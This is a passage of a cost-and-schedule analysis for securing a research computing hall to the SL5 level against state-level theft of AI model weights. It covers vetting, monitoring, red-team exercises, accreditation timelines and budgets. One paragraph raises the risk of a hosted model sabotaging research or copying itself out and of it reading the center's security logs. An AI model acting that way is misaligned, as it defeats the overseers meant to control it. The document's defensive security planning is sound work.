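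Raising pay only at the secure facility could cause resentment among colleagues who do similar work elsewhere on campus. Keeping the ordinary pay scale might be worse, because staff would have a reason to leave for a contractor as soon as they had their clearances. A national laboratory that already employs cleared staff would probably handle both problems more easily.

Only part of the payroll is a new cost of security, because a research center already employs operators and engineers. If ten existing employees filled ten of the 40 positions at their old pay, the center would have to pay 30 new salaries, or $6.0 million a year at the assumed average. It would also need other people to run any ordinary machines those ten had looked after.

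A facility that does classified work also has some fixed staff costs. Jones notes that whether a company employs one cleared person or a thousand, it needs a Facility Security Officer, a cleared US citizen who manages its security obligations. At the example facility, this officer would fill one of the four remaining places.

### Five private vetting levels

A center without a government sponsor would have to vet its own staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close a person's job is to the weights and to critical security systems. Everyone would fill in a private version of the government's application form. The checks, monitoring and personal restrictions would increase with each level.

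| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic checks; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Notice of travel; acceptance of dual authorization |
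| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of sensitive work | Special rules for handling weights; restrictions after leaving |

The organization would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. All 40 people at the example facility would need SenL-5 to work without an escort.

DCSA sells some parts of an investigation separately, and its prices give a rough idea of what private vetting might cost, though a private firm would set its own. An in-depth interview with the applicant costs $1,139, an interview with someone who knows them costs $424 and a record search costs $275. Assuming each person needs one applicant interview, six reference interviews and four record searches, vetting would cost $4,783 per person, or $191,320 for 40 people. Repeating this every 13 months would cost about $177,000 a year, more than 50 times the government's charge for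 continuous vetting. The difference is large because the government's system relies mainly on automated record checks.

Private vetting would also be weaker than the government's. DCSA's list includes a check of the FBI's investigation files for $24 and a search of financial-crime records for $10. A private investigator cannot get this information, and without it a foreign agent might look harmless. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize sensitive operations partly because they don't expect private vetting to catch every sophisticated adversary.

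Suggested ways to get government help with vetting include classified contracts, agreements to share information, and new laws. Information sharing might suit a research center best, because the government could tell the center about a serious concern without taking over the whole vetting process. But a warning helps only if the center is allowed to act on it, and employment law may require the center to give the applicant reasons that the government wants to keep secret.

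Monitoring also raises legal problems. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether the level of monitoring they want is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. A center there might need different procedures from centers in other states, and lawyers to write them.

### A smaller pool of candidates

The citizenship rule for clearances makes hiring harder, and Jones notes that it also applies to temporary eligibility. If we assume that half of the qualified applicants for technical jobs are not citizens, a center that wants three eligible candidates for each of its 40 positions would need 240 qualified applicants instead of 120. Some of the citizens would also drop out because they did not want the investigation, the monitoring or shift work in a windowless building.

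Private vetting could admit people from other countries, but Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out how to screen them to an equivalent standard. An investigator may be unable to check records abroad, or may have to rely on a government that wants the weights.

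## Continuous monitoring and red-team tests

Vetting and hardware inspections will miss some threats, so the center needs analysts who watch the building and the machines day and night for signs of an attack. It also needs to hire people to attack it, to test whether the analysts would notice a real intruder. The monitoring equipment and software would cost a few million dollars. Realistic test attacks are harder to buy, because no private company has the tools and experience of a major state.

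### What the analysts watch

A monitoring center, usually called a security operations center, collects records from all of a site's systems in one place. At the example facility, two analysts would be on duty there at all times.

| What they watch | Useful records | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | A server contacts a machine it has never used before |
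| Administrator actions | Logins, commands, access to copies of the model | A sensitive command has only one approval |
| Firmware | Signed startup records, versions, updates | A record doesn't match the manufacturer's reference |
| Doors | Badge use, door and motion sensors | Something moves in a room that should be empty |
| Staff behavior | Account use, reports of travel and foreign contacts | An engineer opens files unrelated to their work |

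Firmware is the hardest of these to watch. Guo and Tomlinson note that it runs below the operating system, can bypass many security controls, and, if malicious, can remain after the operating system is reinstalled or even the disk is replaced. Monitoring software on an infected server may therefore report that nothing is wrong, so a separate machine has to check the startup records. The Foundation for American Innovation says an attacker who takes over the systems that manage servers and firmware can spread across the whole cluster. It recommends isolating those systems and monitoring them where possible.

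Computer records alone may not reveal a disloyal employee. NIST's security catalog notes that some insider crimes follow disgruntled behavior or conflicts with coworkers, which a manager is more likely to see than an analyst. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want security, legal and human resources staff to run the insider threat program together, and to suspend a person's access when the warning signs become serious enough. Most of these warnings will be false, because many people quarrel at work and very few become spies. The catalog also says that using personnel records this way could raise significant privacy concerns.

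Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because they act on their own inside the system. Thiergart and colleagues similarly warn that a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at this. Letting a hosted model read the center's security logs would be risky, because the monitoring would then depend on something the analysts have to monitor.

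### From alert to response

OmniSOC, a shared monitoring service for US universities and research facilities, says its first-tier analysts work around the clock and sort alerts by the severity of the event and the importance of the system. If they recognize an attack or see an immediate threat, they contact the member's own response team directly. They pass unfamiliar activity to more experienced second-tier analysts, who work out what happened and are on call at night. The response team receives the severity, context and timeline of the incident, and learns whether other members have seen the same thing.

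The more alerts there are, the less time analysts have to examine each one. OmniSOC collects more than 16 terabytes of records a day from all its members, covering more than 17.2 billion events, or about 930 bytes per event. Assuming the example facility produces 500 gigabytes a day, it will record about 540 million events. If one event in a million sets off an alert, the two analysts on duty will have about five minutes for each alert. Tightening the rules to one alert per ten million events would give them about 53 minutes, but an attacker would be more likely to go unnoticed.

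When analysts think an attack is real, they may have to suspend accounts, disconnect servers or stop the machine. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the value of lost computing time makes these decisions harder. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, stopping the whole example facility costs $8,000 an hour, and stopping a 50-server weight enclave costs $800. A four-hour stop for one false alarm a week would cost about $1.7 million a year for the whole facility, or about $170,000 for the enclave.

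These costs are small compared with losing the weights, but an analyst working overnight with one colleague may still hesitate to stop a supercomputer. The center should decide beforehand which alerts justify a shutdown and let the analysts on duty order one without calling a director. The foundation recommends written response plans for incidents that ordinary plans don't cover, such as stolen weights or corrupted checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

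### Too much traffic to inspect

Companies often put a device on their network connection to read traffic and block anything suspicious. This inline inspection works because most of the traffic they worry about passes through a few connections to the outside. In a cluster that trains AI models, most data moves between accelerators inside the building. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that this makes inline inspection less useful, and that the networks linking accelerators have no built-in points where a device could inspect or block traffic.

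The volume of traffic is also very large. Assuming each of the example facility's 4,000 accelerators has a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, the links can together carry 200 terabytes a second. In one second, they could carry as much data as OmniSOC receives from all its members in about 12 days. An inspection device that reads 100 gigabits a second could handle a quarter of one link, so the center would need 16,000 devices, which could cost more than the accelerators. The devices would also delay the traffic, and they could not read it where the accelerators encrypt their links.

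Guo and Tomlinson also write that hardware in very large AI data centers fails every day and sometimes every hour. A failing part can look like an attack. Some defective chips also produce wrong answers without an error message, which an analyst could mistake for sabotage. The example facility is much smaller and would have fewer failures, but its analysts would still need help from engineers who know how the machine normally fails.

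A center can record who exchanged data with whom, and how much, without reading the contents. These records are most useful when a machine repeats the same work, because a change in the pattern stands out. Research projects vary much more, so unusual traffic will often be harmless.

The center can inspect everything that leaves a weight enclave over the network. At the outbound limit of 10 kilobytes a second used earlier, at most 864 megabytes can leave in a day, or 315 gigabytes in a year. The center could keep a full copy on one ordinary drive and search it again whenever analysts learn of a new technique. Analysts still might not recognize stolen data if a thief has disguised it as ordinary answers.

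### The cost of a monitoring center

OmniSOC has published an undated estimate of what a university would pay to run its own round-the-clock monitoring.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Server, storage and software | $67,000 once |
| Four security engineers at $95,380, plus 50 percent for tax and benefits | $572,280 a year |
| Training | $50,000 a year |
| First-year total | $689,280 |

The service uses this estimate to persuade universities to join, so it has a reason to make the alternative look expensive. But the estimate is too low for a center facing state-level attackers, because it covers four people and the example facility has ten analysts.

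Log storage is cheap. OmniSOC normally keeps records for 30 days, which would take 15 terabytes at the example facility. A state-level operation can last for years, so the center would want to keep them much longer. Two copies of three years of records would take 1.1 petabytes and cost $220,000, at the $200,000 per petabyte assumed for the network.

The training price below comes from OmniSOC's estimate, and the other prices are assumptions. We include the alarms because DoD's building costs leave them out.

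| Item | Quantity and price | To set up | Each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and analysis servers | 10 at $50,000 | $0.50 million | |
| Log storage | 1.1 petabytes at $200,000 | $0.22 million | |
| Door and motion alarms | 20,000 square feet at $25 | $0.50 million | |
| Engineers to set up the system | 4 people for a year at $300,000 | $1.20 million | |
| Analysis software | Annual license | | $0.50 million |
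| Analyst training | 10 people at $12,500 | | $0.13 million |
| New servers and storage | Replaced every five years | | $0.14 million |
| Total | | $2.42 million | $0.77 million |

The ten analysts would cost another $2.0 million a year at the average pay assumed earlier, bringing the running cost to about $2.8 million a year. The payroll estimate already includes their pay, so adding the $2.0 million to it would count them twice.

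### Why a shared service conflicts with the air gap

Most universities can get monitoring for much less. OmniSOC gives a typical price of $81,000 to $98,000, apparently per year, for an institution that sends it 50 to 200 gigabytes of records a day. An institution that sends 350 to 500 gigabytes a day pays less than two full-time employees would cost. A part-time security specialist adds $41,000 to $83,000. Joining usually takes 12 to 14 weeks. An attack on one member also teaches the analysts what to look for at the others.

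A related service, ResearchSOC, was designed for large scientific facilities. The National Science Foundation set it up with a $4.9 million award, according to *$4.9 Million Grant Will Protect U.S. Scientific Workflow* (2018), from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, one of the partners. Indiana University, which leads the project, says ResearchSOC is now part of OmniSOC and gets nearly all its funding from contracts with the foundation's major facilities.

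Neither service could monitor an SL5 network, because members send their records to analysts over an outside connection, which an air-gapped network doesn't have. A one-way link for the records would keep attackers from sending commands in, but it would have to carry 500 gigabytes a day. An attacker who hid the weights among the records could send out the 1-terabyte model in two days. The records would also be useful to a spy, since they show how the network is laid out and when each person works.

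The center could still use a shared service for its ordinary network and development servers. It could also carry the service's warnings about new attacks into the SL5 network through the staging area. Several SL5 centers could in principle share one team of analysts, but that team's building would also have to meet SL5. Breaking into the building would help an attacker against every center the team served.

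### How a state-level test differs from a commercial one

In a penetration test, hired hackers search for weaknesses. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guide to testing financial companies, says such a test often examines one system in isolation and doesn't show how an entire organization would cope with a targeted attack. A red team tries to find that out by attacking the organization as a real adversary would.

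In a TIBER-EU test, one company researches who might attack a bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its defenders have to treat the attack as real. The test produces a list of the bank's strengths and weaknesses, not a pass or fail grade.

Britain's scheme, CBEST, has run since 2014 and works similarly. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* divides each assessment into four phases: setting up the test, researching the threats, attacking, and planning repairs. The Bank has found it especially useful to simulate malicious insiders and compromised suppliers, because a company's defenses may be weaker inside its network than at the edge.

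In a state-level test, the red team would also spend months studying the site before acting. It would then try to enter the building, recruit staff, and use software flaws that even the manufacturer doesn't know about. The table roughly compares the effort involved. The team sizes and the price of $300 an hour are assumptions.

| Test | People and time | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial penetration test | 3 people for 4 weeks | 480 | $0.14 million |
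| Financial-sector red-team test | 6 people for 20 weeks | 4,800 | $1.44 million |
| State-level test | 20 people for a year | 40,000 | $12.0 million |

The 20 weeks consist of eight weeks of preparation and 12 weeks of attacks, the minimum for active testing under EU rules for banks. With planning and follow-up, such a test takes roughly 12 to 18 months. Neither scheme appears to have a public standard price, but the ECB cites cost as one reason banks normally take the test only every three years.

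Repairs cost extra. A speaker quoted in the trade publication Professional Security said that 13 CBEST tests found 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. If each tactic needed a separate repair that took an engineer two weeks, at $150 an hour, the repairs after one test would cost about $430,000.

Tests of banks are only a loose guide to testing an SL5 center. Banks' systems must stay connected to customers and other banks, so testing them reveals little about how to attack an air-gapped network in a shielded building. The testers are also far less capable than the SL5 attacker. ECB (2025), the European Central Bank's guidance on hiring testers, asks that the two core members of the threat research team have worked on at least three earlier assignments between them.

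Testing a live center also has dangers. The ECB warns that tests can crash important systems or expose data, so the red team should try to steal a meaningless file of the same size as the weights. If the test includes a break-in, someone has to be able to call off the guards before anyone gets hurt. The testers also need vetting, because their final report will list the best ways into the building.

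### Nevo's quarterly exercises

Nevo proposed in 2025 that the US government itself test strategically important AI systems every three months, arguing that commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced techniques of state-sponsored attackers. The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead these "live-fire" exercises. Testers would break in physically, deceive staff and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and some tests would start with an insider's login. The tested organization would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

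A permanent red team is probably the only way to test a center against something close to the attacker it is meant to keep out. At the assumed $300 an hour, a team of 20 would cost $12 million a year and, if it worked at one site, could spend three months on each exercise. Sharing the team among several sites would lower the cost for each site but leave the team less time to prepare for each exercise.

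The agencies would have reasons to hold back their best tools. If they used an unknown flaw in an exercise, the center would want to repair it and tell the manufacturer, and the agencies could then no longer use it against foreign targets. An exercise without those tools would be less realistic, and the center might not know what the agencies had left out.

A university may also struggle to get on the list, because the government would probably start with the largest AI companies. A research center that hosts one model might have to wait until its sponsor asks for a test. In the meantime, it could pay for the kind of test used in the financial sector, once before it opens and once a year afterward, at $1.44 million each.

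### What a passed test proves

A red team that breaks in proves that a stronger attacker could too, but a failed attempt proves much less about the center's security. If quarterly exercises are independent and each has the same chance of success, the table shows how high that chance could be while still leaving at least a 1 in 20 probability of a given run of failures.

| Failed attacks in a row | Time at four a year | Chance of success that the failures cannot rule out |
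|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 95% |
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 12 | 3 years | 22% |
| 59 | Almost 15 years | 5% |

A center that defeats the red team four times in a row could therefore still lose to an equally good attacker about half the time. The real SL5 attacker would be stronger than the red team and could keep trying for years. The exercises are also not fully independent, because the same testers may overlook the same weakness each time. The center will change its hardware, software and staff between tests, so old results will gradually become less useful. The speaker quoted by Professional Security called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommended combining them with continuous internal testing.

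The center can learn more by giving the red team some of the access that a stronger attacker would have. For example, testers can start with a working login if they cannot find an unknown flaw in the login system, or work with an engineer who has agreed to play the traitor if they cannot bribe one. The exercise then shows whether the next layer of defense holds. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent layers, so the center could test each one separately by assuming that the attacker has already passed the others. This is also cheaper than waiting for the red team to break through every layer without help.

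But testing each layer separately can miss a weakness that several layers share. For example, if the door controls and the network monitors both trust the same server, an attacker who takes over that server may defeat both. The center still needs an occasional full test attack from the outside to look for shared weaknesses.

### A fixed standard and improving AI

AI is making cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the public disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack on it has fallen sharply since 2018. They also say AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, speeds up attacks on undisclosed flaws, and makes fully autonomous attacks possible.

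Defenders can use the same tools, but Nevo expects attackers to adopt them sooner because defenders often need evaluations and approvals first. A weight enclave is an extreme case because every change to its software needs testing and a signature. The air gap gives the center some time, since an attacker has to reach the machine before using a flaw, but it doesn't delay an attacker who already has a device or an accomplice inside.

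Falling attack costs are a problem for a center that takes years to build, because its designers have to choose which attacker to defend against at the start. Suppose that AI halves the cost of an equally good operation every year and that construction takes three years. An operation that initially required the SL5 attacker's full $1 billion budget would cost $125 million when the center opened. North Korea's estimated total investment in cyber operations, $400 million to $800 million, would pay for three to six of them. A state that still spent $1 billion could buy what would have cost $8 billion at the start. If the cost halved every 18 months instead, the same operation would cost $250 million by opening day.

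The halving rate is an assumption, and it would not apply equally to every part of an operation. AI can search for software flaws, but it does much less to help someone walk through a guarded door or carry a drive out of the building. Walls, shielding and the outbound limit should therefore stay effective longer than software, alert rules and the screening of incoming files. The center can build the walls, shielding and outbound limit to last, and plan to replace the others regularly. Budgeting 10 percent of the network's $14.8 million cost for replacements would come to about $1.5 million a year.

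Testing should also start before the building is finished, when a design mistake is much cheaper to correct. A red team could attack one completed rack, one entrance and a small copy of the network. After each test, the center could update the assumptions about the attacker that it made before construction.

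## How long the work takes

A university that decided at the end of 2026 to build a secure computing hall could probably open it in about four and a half years. A national laboratory that already had a sponsor might open one in a little over two. These estimates are for a hall that meets the SCIF rules. Meeting all of SL5 could take longer, because chipmakers do not yet sell accelerators with every security feature that SL5 requires.

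### The order of the work

A center that wants government accreditation has to find a sponsor first. The sponsor is normally the agency that has awarded it a classified contract or plans to, according to Adamo Security, a company that builds SCIFs. Adamo warns that if a center starts construction without an accrediting official's approval, the government can refuse to accredit the room even if it meets the standard.

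The next step is concept approval. In the US military, this certifies that the facility has a clear operational purpose and that no existing SCIF can serve that purpose, according to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, a Navy training course (Cofer and Rau, 2022). A university could fail this test if a nearby national laboratory has spare space in a secure hall.

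The paperwork starts before that approval. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by designers at the engineering company AECOM, lists a risk assessment, a draft construction security plan, and checklists for the building and its TEMPEST measures. The accrediting official uses ODNI's 20-page *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* to set the minimum security requirements, so designers who start before those are set may have to redraw the walls.

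The Navy normally cannot award a construction contract until the security plan is approved. A company that both designs and builds the facility can win the contract earlier, but it cannot start the main work on site without the approved plan. When the entire building is a SCIF, the Navy requires a finished design before builders bid, so design and construction cannot overlap.

An official must accredit the room before anyone may set up a classified network in it, according to a presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers. If the official grants an interim accreditation, the center can move equipment in sooner. Brown and colleagues schedule the computer installation between the interim and final accreditations. The network then needs its own authorization, possibly from a different official.

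The full red-team test cannot start until the network is working. The developer should keep its weights elsewhere until the test is over and the center has fixed the serious weaknesses.

The center can get clearances and order hardware while this work is under way. Clearances take roughly five to eight months on average, so the center should apply for them during construction. If it waited until construction ended, a 243-day clearance would take about a month longer than a seven-month accreditation review. Servers can also arrive and pass inspection before the hall is ready, but the center would have to guard them elsewhere until then.

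### How long each step takes

There appear to be no published figures for how long it usually takes to find a sponsor or get concept approval. *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, draws on data from 105 contractors, universities and industry groups. It finds that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or do not understand how. If an organization has foreign owners or funders, the government commonly takes 40 weeks or more to review their influence.

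Getting the money can take even longer. Cofer and Rau note that military construction budgets are locked three years before construction starts. A center that depended on such a budget and began planning at the end of 2026 could not start building before the end of 2029.

The best figures for construction time come from large commercial data centers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates a median of 24 months in the United States from project approval to running chips. OpenAI had power at the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, within 13 months. These sites are far larger than the example facility, but their builders do not have to line the walls with foil or work under observation.

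Special parts can also delay construction. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* gives delivery times of several months to a year for items such as sound-rated doors, power filters and shielding foil. If the center waits until the design is complete to order a filter, and the filter takes a year to arrive, a 12-month construction job will finish late. Ordering earlier is risky because the government's TEMPEST specialist may ask for different shielding.

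Published accreditation times vary partly because they cover different parts of the process. Bryan Construction says reviews by the Defense Intelligence Agency can take up to seven months. *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the trade magazine *Area Development*, gives 12 to 18 months as typical and warns that new rules could double this to 24 to 36 months. It cites no source and does not say when the period begins, so its figures may include some of the construction. Adamo Security has rarely seen even the smallest project get from bidding to move-in within six months.

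The result also depends on who does the review. MITRE calls SCIF accreditation times "uneven and unpredictable". Only 43 percent of the contractors it surveyed said the Defense Intelligence Agency had applied its requirements similarly in their last few accreditations. A center can reduce the risk of a dispute by photographing the foil and seals before builders cover them, as Cofer and Rau recommend. Without photographs, an inspector who doubts the shielding might want a finished wall opened.

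There is less information about network approval. MITRE reports that a company can wait more than a year for access to SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information. The example facility might get approval faster because its network has no outside connections to review, but few officials will have authorized an isolated cluster of 500 AI servers before.

### Three schedules for the example facility

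The durations below are assumptions guided by these figures. The fast schedule is for a national laboratory with a willing sponsor and an empty hall. The middle schedule is for a university that has to find a sponsor and construct a building. In the slow schedule, every step has problems. Dates assume work starts at the end of 2026.

| Step | Fast (months) | Middle (months) | Slow (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
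| Sponsor and concept approval | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Security plan and design | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Construction | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Facility accreditation | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Network installation and authorization | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Red-team test and repairs | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 26 | 53 | 86 |
| First use | February 2029 | May 2031 | February 2034 |

The two-month accreditation in the fast schedule is very optimistic. Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited* gives that as the average for SCIFs that lost their accreditation less than a year earlier. The slow schedule uses 12 months, the bottom of Area Development's 12-to-18-month range, because that range may include construction. If accreditation alone took 24 to 36 months, the slow schedule would be one to two years longer.

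The fast schedule allows only for the red-team test's 12 weeks of attacks and assumes they reveal nothing that would delay opening. The middle schedule allows for the full 20-week test used for banks, plus two months of repairs. The slow schedule allows for a year-long state-level test and the same two months of repairs.

These six steps form the longest sequence in which each step has to wait for the one before it. Hiring, clearances and hardware orders delay the opening only if the center starts them too late. In the middle schedule, the three steps that need a government decision (concept approval, facility accreditation and network authorization) take 19 months, one month more than construction. Paying builders to work faster would therefore have a limited effect. Even if they finished six months early, the center would not open until November 2030.

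If the official granted interim accreditation three months into the seven-month review, installation could start four months earlier and the middle schedule would fall to 49 months.

A center could save more time by following the SL5 draft's private route, in which its own security officer accredits the building. The center wouldn't need to find a sponsor, and the internal review would take two months, so the middle schedule would fall from 53 months to 42, with first use in June 2030. But the government might later refuse to accredit the room.

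Competition for builders could affect the fast schedule most. Brown and colleagues, like Fisher, say that owners of older SCIFs have until the end of 2028 to upgrade them. In the fast schedule, construction runs from July 2027 to June 2028, when many of those owners will be hiring the same specialists. In the slow schedule, construction starts in January 2029, just after the deadline.

Rules that arrive late can also force a redesign. One contractor told MITRE that it received the guide to what was classified on its project six months after the contract award and had to rebuild everything it had designed. A center working toward SL5 has a similar problem because the standard is still at version 0.1. Thiergart introduced it as "a new Overlay" in a talk at NIST's workshop in July 2026. If a later version requires a separate building for the weight enclave, a center that has already designed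 a single hall would have to start the design again.

### Waiting for chips that meet SL5

A hall that passes accreditation in 2028 would meet the SCIF rules but not all of SL5. Its accelerators would probably still lack some of the required protection, which chipmakers have to include before a design goes to the factory.

Assume a chipmaker starts on the requirements at the end of 2026 and delivers servers four years later, at the end of 2030. By then, a center on the fast schedule would have been open for 22 months with weaker accelerators. It would have to replace them, inspect the new ones and repeat part of the red-team test. On the middle schedule, the new servers would arrive while the red team was still attacking the old ones. Building faster would therefore give a center a SCIF sooner, but it might not help the center reach SL5 sooner.

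### The SL5 Task Force's two goals

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028/2029. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave the goal as three years, which would have meant May 2028. Of the three schedules, only the fast one reaches first use before the end of 2029, but without the required chips.

Nevo wrote in 2025 that the United States was "years away" from this level of protection. He proposes a two- to three-year national effort in which the government would begin with a feasibility study, then fund small pilot facilities that run models but do not do the initial large-scale training, and build full-size centers only after the pilots succeed. At 5 megawatts, the example facility is closer in size to a pilot. It would probably encounter problems that nobody had solved, which is another reason to doubt the fast schedule.

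The SL5 Task Force's other goal is for a company to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, or within three to six months according to its statement of purpose. Either period is far too short to build a facility from scratch, because a single accreditation review can take seven months, a contractor's clearance takes eight on average, and some building parts can take a year to arrive.

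The goal makes sense only if the building, hardware and staff are already in place. Thiergart and colleagues write that capabilities with long lead times "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". Even in the fast schedule, it takes six months after the hall is accredited to set up and authorize the network and then test it. In the middle schedule, those steps take 13 months, so a center would also have to finish some of them before the decision.

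The example facility's 40 staff would cost $8.0 million a year even while the hall held no protected weights. The center could run open models there in the meantime, but it would have to enforce the full security rules from the first day. Otherwise an attacker could plant a device during the years of ordinary use and wait for the protected weights to arrive.

The SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a change of course, AI companies will probably automate their own research before anyone reaches SL5. If so, foreign states could want the model weights most while research centers are still building their defenses.

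### Accelerators that age before the hall opens

Servers can wear out or become outdated before they are used. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the usual replacement cycle at three to six years. The table shows how much of that cycle would remain when the servers were first used if the center bought them at the end of 2026. The five-year column uses the service life assumed earlier.

| Schedule | 3-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
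|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 months | 34 months | 46 months |
| Middle | None | 7 months | 19 months |
| Slow | None | None | None |

A center should therefore commit to the building years before the accelerators arrive. In the middle schedule, the servers need to arrive around April 2030, when the official accredits the hall. The designers still need an early estimate of how much power, cooling and floor strength the racks will require, so they may be designing for machines that don't exist yet.

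A retrofit is much more expensive if the center has to close a working machine room when construction starts. In the middle schedule, 38 months pass between the start of construction and first use. At the $70.1 million a year assumed earlier for the whole machine's computing time, the closure would cost about $222 million, more than the $200 million needed to replace every server. To avoid this loss, the center would need an empty hall or another place to run the machine.

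### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt commercial data center in the United States with a life-cycle value of about $10 billion. They estimated that a one-year delay would cost it about $550 million. In proportion, a 5-megawatt center would lose about $27.5 million. They describe their conclusions as tentative, and a small center may not have the same costs per megawatt as a large one.

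In the same model, the 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, which would be nearly $120 million a year for 5 megawatts. A year's delay costs less than a quarter of that because most of the sales are postponed, not lost. Chips are also among the last things to arrive, so little of the money spent on them sits idle. The loss would be larger if the chips arrived on time but the building was late.

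A public research center usually has no such sales to lose. It gives researchers computing time, often below market price, so a delay may barely show in its accounts. If the 4,000 accelerators are already installed, each year of waiting wastes 35 million accelerator-hours. If they have not arrived, researchers get the hours later, but some researchers will have moved to other work by then. A team with a three-year grant that starts on the planned opening date would lose a third of its time to a one-year delay. The developer may also have retired the model by the time outsiders can study it, which would make their findings less useful.

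The center would still have some bills to pay during the delay, depending on what it had already hired or bought.

| What is idle for a year | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 people at $200,000 | $8.0 million |
| A 50-server weight enclave | $20 million spread over five years | $4.0 million |
| All 500 servers | $200 million spread over five years | $40.0 million |

A center with a full staff and an idle enclave would waste $12.0 million a year, while one that had installed all 500 servers would waste $48.0 million. These figures overlap with Carnegie's $25 million and with the market value of the lost computing time, so adding them together would count some of the loss twice. The center can avoid much of the waste by tying hiring and server deliveries to progress in construction and accreditation instead of to fixed dates.

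## What the whole upgrade costs

Upgrading the example facility would cost about $88 million before it opens and $13 million a year afterward, for a total of $151 million through the first five years of use. The low and high estimates of that total are $86 million and $464 million. More than half of the difference between them depends on whether the center has to replace its accelerators.

All three estimates are for a retrofit that puts the whole hall and all 500 servers on the SL5 network. The weight enclave contains 50 of those servers in the low and middle estimates and all 500 in the high estimate. The amounts are in millions of 2026 dollars, without interest or inflation.

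| Cost | Paid | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Once | 27.6 | 32.0 | 38.4 | Derived |
| Working inside an existing hall | Once | 1.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 | Derived |
| Shielded racks | Once | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5 | Assumed |
| Isolated network | Once | 7.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 | Assumed |
| Hardware inspection and spare parts | Once | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | Assumed |
| Replacing accelerators | Once | 0.0 | 20.0 | 200.0 | Assumed |
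| Background investigations | Once | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Sourced |
| Pay while staff wait for clearances | Once | 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.7 | Derived |
| Monitoring equipment and setup | Once | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | Assumed |
| Red-team test and repairs | Once | 1.4 | 1.9 | 12.4 | Assumed |
| One-time total | | 43.3 | 87.6 | 323.6 | |
| Staff | Yearly | 6.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | Assumed |
| Network replacements | Yearly | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Assumed |
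| Repeat inspections | Yearly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Assumed |
| Monitoring, without analysts' pay | Yearly | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Assumed |
| Red-team test and repairs | Yearly | 1.4 | 1.9 | 12.4 | Assumed |
| Yearly total | | 8.6 | 12.7 | 28.0 | |
| Five-year total | | 86.3 | 151.1 | 463.6 | |

"Sourced" lines multiply an official price by the number of staff. "Derived" lines apply published factors or waiting times to the hypothetical facility, and "assumed" lines use prices with no published source. Sourced and derived lines make up only 27 percent of the middle total.

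For the network, inspections and monitoring, the low value is half the middle one and the high value is double it. The low value for the secure room uses the lowest threat category, and the high value adds 20 percent for a complex design. The low value for staff assumes that ten existing employees fill a quarter of the jobs, and the high value assumes an average cost of $250,000 per person. The high value for testing is for a year-long state-level test every year instead of the kind of test used for banks.

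Thiergart and colleagues require enclave racks to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The extra cost of $100,000 per rack is a new assumption. The middle estimate includes it for 13 racks, and the high estimate includes it for all 125.

In the middle estimate, staff are the largest cost over five years, at $44.9 million, or 30 percent of the total. The secure room costs $37.8 million, including the added expense of building it in an existing hall.

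Even the high estimate excludes lost computing time, electricity and the formal verification of custom parts. It also excludes research on detecting data crafted to corrupt models, which Thiergart and colleagues expect organizations to invest in but a small center could hardly afford alone. Nobody yet sells an accelerator with every feature SL5 requires, so the center might have to buy its enclave servers twice, which would add another $20 million.

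### What moves the total most

Each row below changes one assumption in the middle estimate.

| Change | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| None | $151.1 million |
| Replace no accelerators | $131.1 million |
| Replace all 4,000 accelerators | $331.1 million |
| State-level red-team test every year | $214.1 million |
| Secure 40,000 square feet | $188.9 million |
| Secure 10,000 square feet | $132.2 million |
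| Network costs twice as much | $173.4 million |

Replacing every accelerator more than doubles the total. The assumed price is $50,000 per accelerator, for the servers alone. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, gives a similar figure of about $45,000 per NVIDIA H100, a Hopper chip, for the capital cost of a whole data center. The assumed price may therefore be somewhat high, although newer chips also cost more.

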